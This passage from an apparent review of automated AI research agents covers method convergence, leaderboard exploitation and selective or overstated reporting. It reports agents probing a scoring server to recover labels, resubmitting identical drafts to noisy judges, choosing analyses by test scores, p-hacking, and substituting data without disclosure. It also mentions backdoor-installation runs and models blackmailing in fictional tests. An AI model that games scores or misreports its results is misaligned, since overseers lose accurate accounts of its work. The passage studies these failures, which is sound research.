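The comparison between the teams relies on the score, which the agents also found ways to exploit. On a mathematics dataset, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it used that answer and ignored the weak model. On a coding dataset, agents were supposed to train a model to judge programs, but they ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also worked out which solutions came from the same language model, because some models' solutions were correct more often.

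Other hacks used the scoring server, which accepted unlimited submissions. Agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. They also changed the answer to a single question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these hacks. Limiting submissions suppressed them only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says that the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries, and the main results use the chat dataset because it was harder to exploit.

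The legitimate methods transferred unevenly. The best one achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Another achieved 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the result by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78 on the chat dataset, where another method had scored 0.93.

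One failed transfer is little evidence about the rest of the agents' ideas, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough. Still, they found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data. Convergence is therefore riskier than it appears from the score, because if a team has explored only one family of methods and that family depends on a peculiarity of the test, the laboratory has few alternatives to try next.

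### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed in August 2026 with a larger study at Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and each team worked for up to 48 hours.

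The score combined three to five safety benchmarks for each failure. The evaluator calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved therefore scored zero.

A method also had to preserve the model's general ability. The evaluator rejected it if the 95% confidence interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lay entirely below the original model's. A method usually failed only if a score dropped by more than 11 to 13 points, so the rule prevented a collapse in ability but allowed considerable losses. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

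The best methods improved on the original model for all ten failures, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. To test whether human guidance helped, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. They gave each of 30 new runs one idea, with instructions to implement it faithfully before changing it or moving on. These runs scored about the same as 30 others that chose their own directions.

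The agents' choices of method were often very uniform within a problem, though the favoured method differed between problems. On flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this uniformity to the dominant literature on each problem.

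Human researchers may converge for the same reason. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. On flattery and power seeking, a judge model rated the winning agent methods about as novel as the human ideas. Without a larger sample of humans working on the same problem, it is hard to say how much of the uniformity is specific to agents.

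### When starting directions wear off

Chen and colleagues tested diverse starting directions more thoroughly on jailbreaks. They ran seven teams with no human idea, seven whose five agents all received the same human idea, and seven whose agents each received a different one. They sorted the methods into eight families, so the maximum entropy is 3 bits.

The teams with five different ideas began with an average entropy of 1.9 bits, and the teams that shared one idea began with 1.5. That difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three groups were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 families. Their scores were also similar, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead. Entropy was measured within each team and then averaged, so these figures don't show whether all 21 teams settled on the same family.

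This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which different starting directions preserved diversity and raised the score. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Wen and colleagues gave vague directions that left room for many methods, while Chen and colleagues gave complete proposals and explicitly allowed agents to abandon them if another mechanism clearly performed better. Chen's agents also started a fresh session for each method and read a leaderboard before choosing what to do, which would steer each new session toward methods that had already succeeded.

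Removing the forum might keep the agents on different methods for longer, but it might also slow their progress. In a test on flattery, a team with the forum closed 23.3% of the safety gap over its first 150 methods, and a team without it closed 17.1%. Each condition had only one run in this test, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same condition varied by more than this difference. A laboratory could isolate the agents until each had properly tested its own direction and then open the forum, though neither study tested this.

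Another option is to filter new proposals. In two further runs, agents could train a method only if a judge model rated it surprising enough. The methods became much more novel than the human ideas, while the benchmark score improved on flattery and stayed about the same on power seeking. In separate simulated conversations, the novel power-seeking method was much safer than the usual one, but the novel flattery method was worse. The agents could evidently produce unusual methods that scored well, though they seldom did so without the filter.

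Using different models may help less than it appears. In Kong and colleagues' conversation experiments, mixing model families did not reliably broaden the range of subjects the models explored, and neither did any of twelve other interventions. However, those models received no information from outside their conversation, while research agents receive experimental results that can redirect them.

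### Similarity among generated ideas

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), a larger comparison of research ideas, also found overlap across models. Tang and Yang used five language models and five agent frameworks to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Every idea started from five related papers, and the prompts asked for something novel. They converted each idea into a numerical vector and calculated the average distance between ideas in the same area.

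The generated ideas were closer together, with an average distance of 0.554, than the human papers, which averaged 0.599. Even ideas from different models were closer together (0.570) than the human papers. The generated ideas also stayed closer to their starting papers (0.322 on average) than later human papers citing those starting papers did (0.410).

These differences are consistent but modest, and part of them may come from wording. Deng and colleagues show that, with this kind of measurement, two human ideas with almost the same meaning can score as dissimilar, while a model's descriptions of a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope score as similar. Human authors vary their phrasing more than models do, so distance between vectors can exaggerate the difference in ideas. Four of the five models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, but size probably doesn't explain the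 result, since the fifth, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range of ideas.

*ResearchGym* (2026) partly avoids the wording problem by comparing the algorithms agents proposed for five real research tasks. On a task about learning new skills without losing old ones, all four agent-generated methods combined small trainable additions to a model with a penalty for changing important parameters. On a task about explaining predictions from time series, four of five methods were variants of one existing technique. The methods had different names, and the prompt had strongly encouraged the agents to consider many ideas or search the literature for inspiration.

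### A bias, or a response to what works?

Agents that learn from their results should converge to some extent. If self-training works and the alternatives don't, a team that keeps dividing its time equally among them wastes most of it. Chen and colleagues found signs of such learning. When working on jailbreaks and on a model's failure to admit uncertainty, the agents switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation once preference optimisation performed better.

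They also tested how much the favoured approach helped on flattery by forbidding parts of it. Agents restricted to ordinary supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the safety gap. Agents that could also use a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from an improved version of itself, closed 18.7%, and unrestricted agents closed 26.4%. Each condition again had one run, but the differences are large, so the agents seem to have had a good reason to settle on this approach for flattery.

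Convergence is harder to justify for the team without directions in the earlier study, which settled on a few families of methods and finished well below a team that explored more of them. Claude's ideas were skewed before any experiments, which suggests that the search was uneven from the start. The poor result could still have been bad luck, since even a sensible search sometimes stops in the wrong place.

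An uneven search can also make the method tried most often look better than it is. Suppose scores from two families of methods follow the same normal distribution. If agents make 40 attempts in the first family and five in the second, the best score will be, on average, about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean in the first and about 1.2 in the second. A leaderboard would show the first family ahead because the agents had tried it more often, and agents that read the leaderboard would try it even more.

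Studies disagree about whether a narrow search lowers the final score. *FML-bench* (2025) found that, among agent systems using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better on machine learning research tasks. The systems differed in other ways too, so breadth may not have caused the improvement. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a test of financial research, runs with less similar ideas in each round also tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between similarity and score over 28 runs. But the final collection could include only signals that differed enough from one another, so the scoring itself rewarded diversity.

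Chen and colleagues found no correlation between breadth and performance. They note that teams made about 80% of their total gain in the first quarter of a run, which they call the exploratory phase. These early gains are weak evidence for exploration, because diversity declined only slightly over the run. The best score so far also tends to rise fastest at the beginning, even if agents draw methods at random from an unchanging pool.

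For a better comparison, experimenters could first ask isolated agents for their plans before they see any results, which would reveal their initial preferences. They could then plant different early results for different teams, as in the earlier test for legitimate refinement, and see whether most teams still chose self-training.

The experimenters would also give each family the same number of attempts and test the winners on new data and models. If the neglected families did as well as the usual ones, convergence would have led the laboratory to miss useful alternatives. The experiment would need several teams in each condition, because agents that share a forum do not produce independent runs.

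In open-ended research, agents have less chance to correct an initial lean. An agent trying to reduce flattery can see that preference optimisation has raised the flattery score and change its approach. Agents studying why honesty training wears off might all start with the explanation most common in the literature and find some support for it, with no score to show that a neglected explanation was better. Assigning different explanations at the start would at least give the laboratory results to compare, provided each agent had to test its explanation properly before reading the others' findings.

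## Pursuing scores and impressive-looking results

If agents are studying why honesty training wears off, a score would help them abandon a bad explanation, but they could also pursue the score instead of an answer. Because one direction on any score counts as better, agents that pursue the same score will all push their projects that way, which makes this bias easier to predict than most.

Three behaviours are easy to confuse. An agent *maximises a proxy score* when it chooses actions because they raise the score, such as rewriting the honesty training data to resemble the benchmark's trick questions. It *selects favourable results* when it runs twelve analyses and reports only the two that worked, even if every number in its paper is correct. It *overstates* its results when it claims more in the write-up than they support, for example by presenting a two-point gain on one small model as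 a way to stop honesty training from wearing off.

These behaviours call for different checks. A new benchmark will expose an agent that tuned its method to the old one. Only a full list of attempts shows how many results the agent threw away. Someone has to compare the paper's claims with the agent's records to catch an overstatement.

### How graded training could produce them

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (such as a set of unit tests or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If a shortcut scores as well as real work, training reinforces the shortcut too. Over thousands of tasks, a model might learn to work out what the grader measures and aim for that.

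Training could also teach an agent to make several attempts and submit only the best one, if the grader sees only the final submission. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $q$, an agent that picks the best of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. With $q = 0.3$ and five attempts, that is 83%, and the failed attempts carry no penalty. This is good practice in programming, where a reliable test can identify the attempt that works, but it does harm when the measurement is noisy, because the best-looking attempt may only be the luckiest.

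Overstatement pays if the grader cannot check what it reads. Suppose a claim of success earns an extra reward $b$ if the grader believes it and costs $c$ if the grader finds it false, which happens with probability $d$. An unjustified claim gains on average when

$$(1-d)\,b > d\,c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad d < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

If the penalty is twice the gain, overstating pays unless the grader catches more than a third of the false claims.

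This is only an argument, since none of the experiments below varied how the model was trained. The habit could also come from models' training text. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of those that used statistical methods reported only null findings in their abstracts, and over 90% highlighted significant ones. On the other hand, a language model has no career that depends on surprising results, as *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) points out. Developers also train models to be honest, which should work against overstatement. Running the same model on the same dataset before and after reinforcement learning would help separate these influences.

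### Three projects at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes agents pursuing scores on real safety research. In each run, a fleet of four to six Claude agents worked on one task for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. Software scored every submission on a hidden test and posted the result on a leaderboard. The agents could read each other's submissions and comments.

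The researchers also held check-ins, in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without a competition. A judge model then rated the agent on a scale from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the outcome the researchers wanted).

One task was to teach a model bundles of associations, such as a colour, an animal and a shape that belong together, without making it less coherent. The best score rose in steady steps, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The check-ins showed that one agent had stopped its own run to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public test as uninformative and started working directly on the hidden score. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made at least ten near-duplicate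 submissions in a row. When asked, it said that the final ranking took each agent's best result and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

The second task was to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, that would survive random further training. By mistake, the researchers had set a test so easy that the agents reached the maximum score immediately. The agents then built harder tests of their own, improved their methods against those, and eventually found a way to install backdoors that survived such training. Arcadia Impact calls this by far its most successful run, and suggests that the agents were free to pursue the intended goal because they could not raise their score any further.

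The agents still pursued scores, but they replaced one that could no longer distinguish good methods from bad ones with others that could. The task may have made this switch unusually easy, since anyone can make a durability test harder by attacking the backdoor more strongly. There is no equally obvious way to build a harder test of whether an explanation is right.

The last task was the most open-ended and went worst. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were adopting Claude's opinions by talking to it. Model judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, so they kept resubmitting identical drafts, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

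The researchers intervened three times. First, they posted comments asking the agents to try new things, and the agents made slightly larger changes to the wording before going back to resubmitting. When the researchers changed the scoring weights, the agents worked out that half of the score now came from a debating judge, ran debates on models of their own, concluded that the scores were still noisy, and went back to resubmitting. Finally, the researchers supplied a draft that one of them had written separately. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly, and went back to resubmitting.

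It is debatable whether this was drift. The agents' original instruction was to maximise the score, and they put it ahead of later comments. In the trading simulations, sticking to the original instruction in this way would have counted as resistance to drift. The agents did move away from what the researchers wanted, but the score had been a poor measure of that from the start.

### What the reruns and check-ins add

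Arcadia Impact repeated two of the projects. The backdoor fleet, with one fewer agent, again concluded that the test was too easy, built stronger attacks and tried equivalent strategies. The researchers reran the blog post task with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of Claude Fable 5, for 16 hours instead of six, with a different number of agents and no interventions. The new agents also resubmitted identical drafts. Both blog post fleets chose the same unusual piece of evidence, Claude's share of the changes to a widely used evaluation program.

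The resubmission happened again with a different model, which suggests that it was not an accident of one run. The cause may lie more in the task and its scoring than in either model, although both models come from the same developer. Two runs per task are too few to estimate how often resubmission happens.

One incident in the rerun suggests that an agent's context also affects whether it chases scores. After restarting with a fresh context, an agent stopped resubmitting rivals' drafts and collected data to analyse from the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. When it then lost first place on the leaderboard, it immediately went back to chasing the score. The restart may have removed a history of score-chasing that the agent would otherwise have imitated, as in the experiments on inherited drift. But its return to score-chasing shows that a leaderboard can bring the behaviour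 back without that history, so regular restarts would probably not be enough to prevent it.

The check-ins are weaker evidence than the strings of identical submissions, which do not depend on anyone's account of them. An agent can give a false account of its goal, as Arcadia Impact acknowledges, and the ratings depend on another model's interpretation of that account. The question about competition is also leading, because it reveals to the agent which influence the researchers suspect.

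The assignment may have encouraged the worst behaviour. It set the conclusion in advance and asked for evidence on one side only, and Arcadia Impact's researchers accept that the agents may have inferred that misrepresentation was acceptable. Without a matching run on a neutral question, nobody can tell how much this contributed. The association project had no preset conclusion, so this cannot explain its near-duplicate submissions. The three projects are also illustrative cases, so they don't show what a typical run looks like.

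### Why the best of many noisy scores rises

Resubmission works because a leaderboard usually keeps the best score. Suppose a draft deserves a score of 50, and each judgment adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. If the agent submits the identical draft repeatedly, its best score tends to rise above 50 even though the draft hasn't improved.

| Identical submissions | Draft's true quality | Expected best score |
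|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 57.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 61.2 |
| 200 | 50 | 63.7 |

The chance that the $k$-th submission sets a new record is $1/k$, because each of the first $k$ scores is equally likely to be the highest. The expected number of records over 200 submissions is therefore

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{200} \approx 5.9$$

A chart of the best score so far would rise in about six steps and look much like steady research progress.

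Suppose another agent spends a day on real work and writes a draft that deserves 55. If it submits once, it has about a 5% chance of beating the best score from the 200 identical drafts. The leading agent's next resubmission has only a 0.5% chance of setting a record, but it takes seconds. An agent that cares only about its rank could resubmit hundreds of times in the day it took to write the better draft, so resubmitting would be the sensible strategy.

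The remedy is to score the leading entries again on fresh judgments and ignore the old scores. The average of ten new judgments of the unimproved draft would be close to 50, with a standard error of about 1.6. A laboratory could announce from the start that it will rank agents this way, which would remove most of the reason to resubmit. Rescoring would correct for noise but not for a score that measures the wrong thing, so a draft that flatters the judges would still score well.

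### Choosing among results

An agent that runs many different experiments and reports the best one can benefit from luck without submitting anything twice. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry a machine learning project from idea to paper. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have seen it in training.

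For each project they collected five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and vice versa. Test data should be used only for a final check, so a sound selection process would lead to the same choice with either set of test scores.

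| Candidate selected (200 trials per cell) | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best on training and validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst on training and validation, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems favoured high test scores, but The AI Scientist v2 did so much more strongly. The software is partly at fault because it showed test results to the model that made the selection. A developer could fix this by withholding the test results from that model.

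The same study also contains evidence against a general tendency to choose flattering numbers. Luo and colleagues offered the systems two equally valid accuracy measures and corrupted the test labels so that one of them came out lower. In all 20 runs, Agent Laboratory reported only the measure that the task description listed first, including the ten runs in which that measure was the less favourable. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both measures or substituted others. The systems chose carelessly, but not in a way that made their results look better. Both systems relied on models that are now dated.

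More recent agents select heavily among possible analyses when asked for a striking result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a job-support programme that had 2,000 participants and no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured after 6 and 12 months. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, participants and statistical model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a p-value of 0.05 or less in 54% of datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, so an analysis fixed in advance should reach that threshold in about 5% of datasets.

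If the 18 measurements were independent, an agent that tested each one once and reported the best would find a significant result in about 60% of datasets ($1 - 0.95^{18}$). To reach 98%, it would need about 76 independent tests. Opus 5.5 could therefore have reached its rate just by testing each measurement once, while GPT-6-Luna must also have been choosing among subgroups or statistical models.

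Gunsilius and colleagues checked this by rerunning the agent on random tenths of its data. GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of the samples where that analysis looked at least as significant as before, but in only 0.3% of the others. They used these frequencies to calculate a multiplier for the p-value, which is the agent's chance of choosing an analysis when it looks that significant divided by its overall chance of choosing it. The median multiplier was 19, which would turn a reported p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. With this correction and an allowance for the limited number of reruns, the false positive rate fell from 98% to 5.1%.

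The correction takes hundreds of reruns per finding and loses some real discoveries. In a version with a true effect, a planned test detected the effect 79% of the time, and the corrected test detected it about half the time. The correction also works poorly if the agent rarely makes the same choice twice. For 19 of 99 datasets, the agent did not choose the original analysis in any rerun. The correction would be hard to apply to an agent that designs a six-day research project, because that agent has many more options.

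The request explains much of the selection, because asking for one compelling finding more or less means asking for the best-looking result. But the prompt also told agents to explain their choice and discuss its exploratory nature, and trying to limit the search did not reliably prevent selection. On real survey data about immigration, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search and still chose its analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was significant. Selection also varies among current models and settings. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 was asked for the most statistically compelling result on data from a well-known minimum wage study, it kept to the same analysis whatever the data showed.

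Users outside research ask for the same thing. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people compare versions of a product on random groups of users. In some sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until it produces a significant result. For example, it suggested removing readings from unfavourable days. Some users had asked directly whether any seven-day period would give a significant result. The paper does not report how often this happened, and the agent was going along with its users, so the paper provides little evidence of what the agent would do unprompted.

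### A belief is enough to steer the search

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave some Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents a short statement of belief, for example that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and gave others the opposite belief. They told the agents to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results, and then chose one of the 100 models to report.

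Agents with opposite beliefs began with almost identical results. The gap between their results grew over the ten rounds and widened again when the agents chose a final model. On the immigration question, it was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. It shrank but persisted when the experimenters scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes.

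The agents' notes show how this happens without obvious misconduct. Two agents with opposite beliefs found nearly the same negative association. One took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and added controls for them, and either step is defensible. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 final analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined.

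The agents with sceptical beliefs reported smaller effects, so not all of these agents leaned toward impressive results. The experiment shows that an agent can select results without being told to, and that it selects in the direction of its existing beliefs. Other studies cited by Miao and colleagues found that suggesting a direction produced only modest shifts, and that large shifts appeared only after explicit prompting had overcome a model's tendency to avoid p-hacking. In the honesty project, the belief might be the hypothesis that the agent wrote down on the first day.

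### When the write-up goes further than the results

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) shows that selection of results and overstatement can occur separately. Claude Code and Codex each analysed immigration data 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with an instruction to choose the defensible approach whose result was closest to the hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code, which is within the uncertainty, and hardly changed for Codex.

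The conclusions changed much more. According to a summary in *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post, Claude Code went from supporting the hypothesis in 10% of its reports to supporting it in 90%. Codex went from three reports in 20 to five in 20. Codex also more often declared support based on either of two measures, which gave the hypothesis two chances to succeed. A supervisor who read only Claude Code's conclusions would have received opposite answers from similar estimates. Here too the prompt asked for a result in a particular direction, so the experiment measures how easily an agent will overstate its findings, not how often it does so unasked.

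Even without such a prompt, agents sometimes mislead readers by leaving out how they obtained a number. In another test, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so an honest method could not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and four of those runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. The papers did not always disclose the change. The researchers found no sign that either system had trained on test data, and they attribute the substitutions to internal feedback that favours quick, high-scoring solutions. Most of the 135 papers in Welleck's larger test failed an integrity check, which suggests that systems newer than the 2025 ones also misreport results.

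A supervisor who reads only the paper is unlikely to notice any of this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect four kinds of flaw, including selection of favourable results, in a balanced set of projects. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper and 74% when also given the logs and code, though even then it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Outsiders often lack the necessary records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

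### Whether a visible score explains the difference

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' two-paper study did almost the opposite, giving up marketable claims in favor of negative results. One difference is that these agents had no leaderboard.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. Arcadia Impact's most successful agents were those whose score had stopped rising. Luo and colleagues asked The AI Scientist v2 to choose four of 20 datasets, with or without the best earlier score shown beside each. Without the scores, 18% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, close to an even spread. With them, 47% did. It's unclear whether the system was trying to look good, since a high earlier score is also harder to beat.

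A visible score can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in Chen and colleagues' study had one and still did useful work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which covers the same study, reports that agents in one run against deception made more than 150 submissions and closed 82% of the safety gap, and that runs on that problem averaged 85%. Agreement between runs is limited evidence of real improvement, because in the invented example the best of 200 noisy scores would vary by only about two points from run to run even though nothing had improved. Stronger evidence is that the best methods also worked on the benchmark hidden from the agents. Because the score combined several benchmarks, an agent had little to gain from exploiting just one. In the earlier Anthropic experiment, by contrast, agents used unlimited submissions to find random seeds that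 happened to score well and even to find individual labels.

The two-paper agents did get feedback, from their reviewing subagent. Claiming less was an easy way to address it, just as resubmitting was an easy way to climb Arcadia Impact's leaderboard. Both groups may have tended to do whatever most easily satisfied the available feedback, which would lead to modest papers under a critical reviewer and inflated scores under a noisy judge. This is a guess, because the studies also differ in their tasks, software and number of agents.

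A laboratory could test whether agents chase scores because they can see them or because resubmitting brings easy gains. It would give identical agents the same research task and vary whether they see their scores while they work and whether the ranking uses each agent's best submission or a single final one. If seeing scores drives this behavior, hiding them should lead to more new experiments under either ranking rule. If easy gains drive it, agents should stop resubmitting once only the final entry counts, even if they can see every score. Another group could work without scores and receive comments from a reviewer who objects to timid claims as strongly as to exaggerated ones. Agents that merely satisfy their feedback would then produce bolder papers, whether or not they had better evidence.

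## Whether safety research drifts toward capabilities work

*Capabilities work* is research that makes models more able in general, such as developing a better training recipe or a cheaper way to run a model. An agent trying to raise a safety score may end up doing this work, because more able models score higher on many safety tests. The case that safety projects drift toward capabilities work rests on argument and on comparisons of models' test scores, not on observations of research agents.

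### An unclear border

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines differential safety progress as improving a model's safety disproportionately more than its other attributes. By that standard, a method that makes a model better at everything, including honesty, is capabilities work. The standard is hard to apply because one change often affects both safety and capabilities. A more capable model causes fewer accidents but could do more damage if misused. People also prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to satisfy them tends to make it more capable.

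A project can be labelled safety research even if it is capabilities work. Ren and colleagues note that work by safety teams often counts as safety research by default. They also describe how the term "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, came to also mean improving models' mathematics. An agent that learned the field from its papers could therefore choose a capabilities project and call it safety research without misreporting anything.

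### Quick feedback and agents trained on it

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the feedback available to capabilities and safety researchers. A capabilities researcher can train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. A safety researcher can't safely deploy a powerful model to see whether it does serious harm, so safety research relies on proxies such as honesty tests, and someone has to judge what they imply. The forum post *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* gives the extreme case, in which nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the model.

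Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up capabilities research more than safety research. One of his examples is SWE-bench Verified, where the best score rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. The example also shows that capabilities metrics are less reliable than they look. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, after an audit found faulty tests and problems that models had already seen in training.

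These arguments are about how fast agents make progress, not what they choose to work on. Agents could be far more productive at capabilities work and still never do any when asked for safety research. A laboratory can also favour capabilities without any drift by its agents. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a scenario in which people allocate 50% of the computing power to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

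Feedback could still influence an agent's choices. Suppose an agent keeps doing the same kind of work after an experiment that shows visible progress, and switches to the other kind after one that doesn't. If capabilities experiments show progress with probability $a$ and safety experiments with probability $b$, the long-run share of its experiments that go to capabilities is

$$\frac{1-b}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

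With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, that share is two thirds, even if the agent has no preference for capabilities and the safety experiments are just as valuable. The same rule would favour safety work wherever safety had the clearer measure.

Builders may also write such a rule into the software. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes a policy that uses experimental feedback and the remaining resources to decide which research directions get more effort. This is sensible when all the directions serve the same goal and their feedback is comparable. In a programme that mixes safety and capabilities work, it could give too little effort to a safety question whose results take longer to interpret.

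The agents' training may add to the effect, though this is only a conjecture. Lermen points out that capabilities suit reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as code and mathematics. An agent trained this way has had far more practice at raising a score than at working out what an ambiguous result means. In the honesty project, it might turn to the training recipe because that is the part it knows how to improve.

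### Safety scores that rise with ability

Ren and colleagues tested how closely safety scores track general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means both measures rank the models in the same order.

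| Benchmark (a higher score means safer) | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| QuALITY: questions on long texts, used in scalable oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS: recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Avoiding sycophancy (repeating the user's preferred answer) | −0.67 |
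| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, which lets a developer present a more capable model as a safer one. The paper calls this *safetywashing*. An agent given one of those benchmarks as its target could do the same thing unintentionally.

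The way a benchmark converts answers into a score can create the link. Suppose a model is right in a fraction $q$ of its answers and always states the same confidence $c$. Its Brier score, a common measure of whether stated confidence matches reality, is

$$(q-c)^2 + q(1-q)$$

where lower is better. The first term measures miscalibration, and the second shrinks as accuracy rises above one half. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so has no calibration error and scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but claims 99% is overconfident, yet it scores about 0.10. An agent told to improve the Brier score could therefore succeed by making the model more knowledgeable while it became less honest about its uncertainty. In Ren and colleagues' data, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 0.20.

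These models are now old, and later studies give a more mixed picture. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested models from 2024 and 2025 on R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when the study covered only nine models, so correlations from a small group of models are not very reliable.

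In the same study, more able models were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between ability and avoiding this behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, a difference within the uncertainty. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety in its tests of agents. Whether ability counts as safety progress therefore depends heavily on the measure, and an agent that picks its own measure can determine the answer without realizing it.

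Correlations across models are also limited evidence about a single project. A safety score may rise reliably with ability but by so little that improving general ability is a poor way to raise it. The models in these studies differ in their safety training, so the correlations don't show what would happen if an agent improved one model's general ability without changing the rest of its training.

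### A better model and an unanswered question

Suppose honesty training brings a model to 70 points on a truthfulness benchmark and later training reduces its score to 60. An agent improves the general training recipe and produces a model that starts at 85 and falls to 75. The final score is 15 points higher, but later training still lowers the score by 10 points, and nobody knows why.

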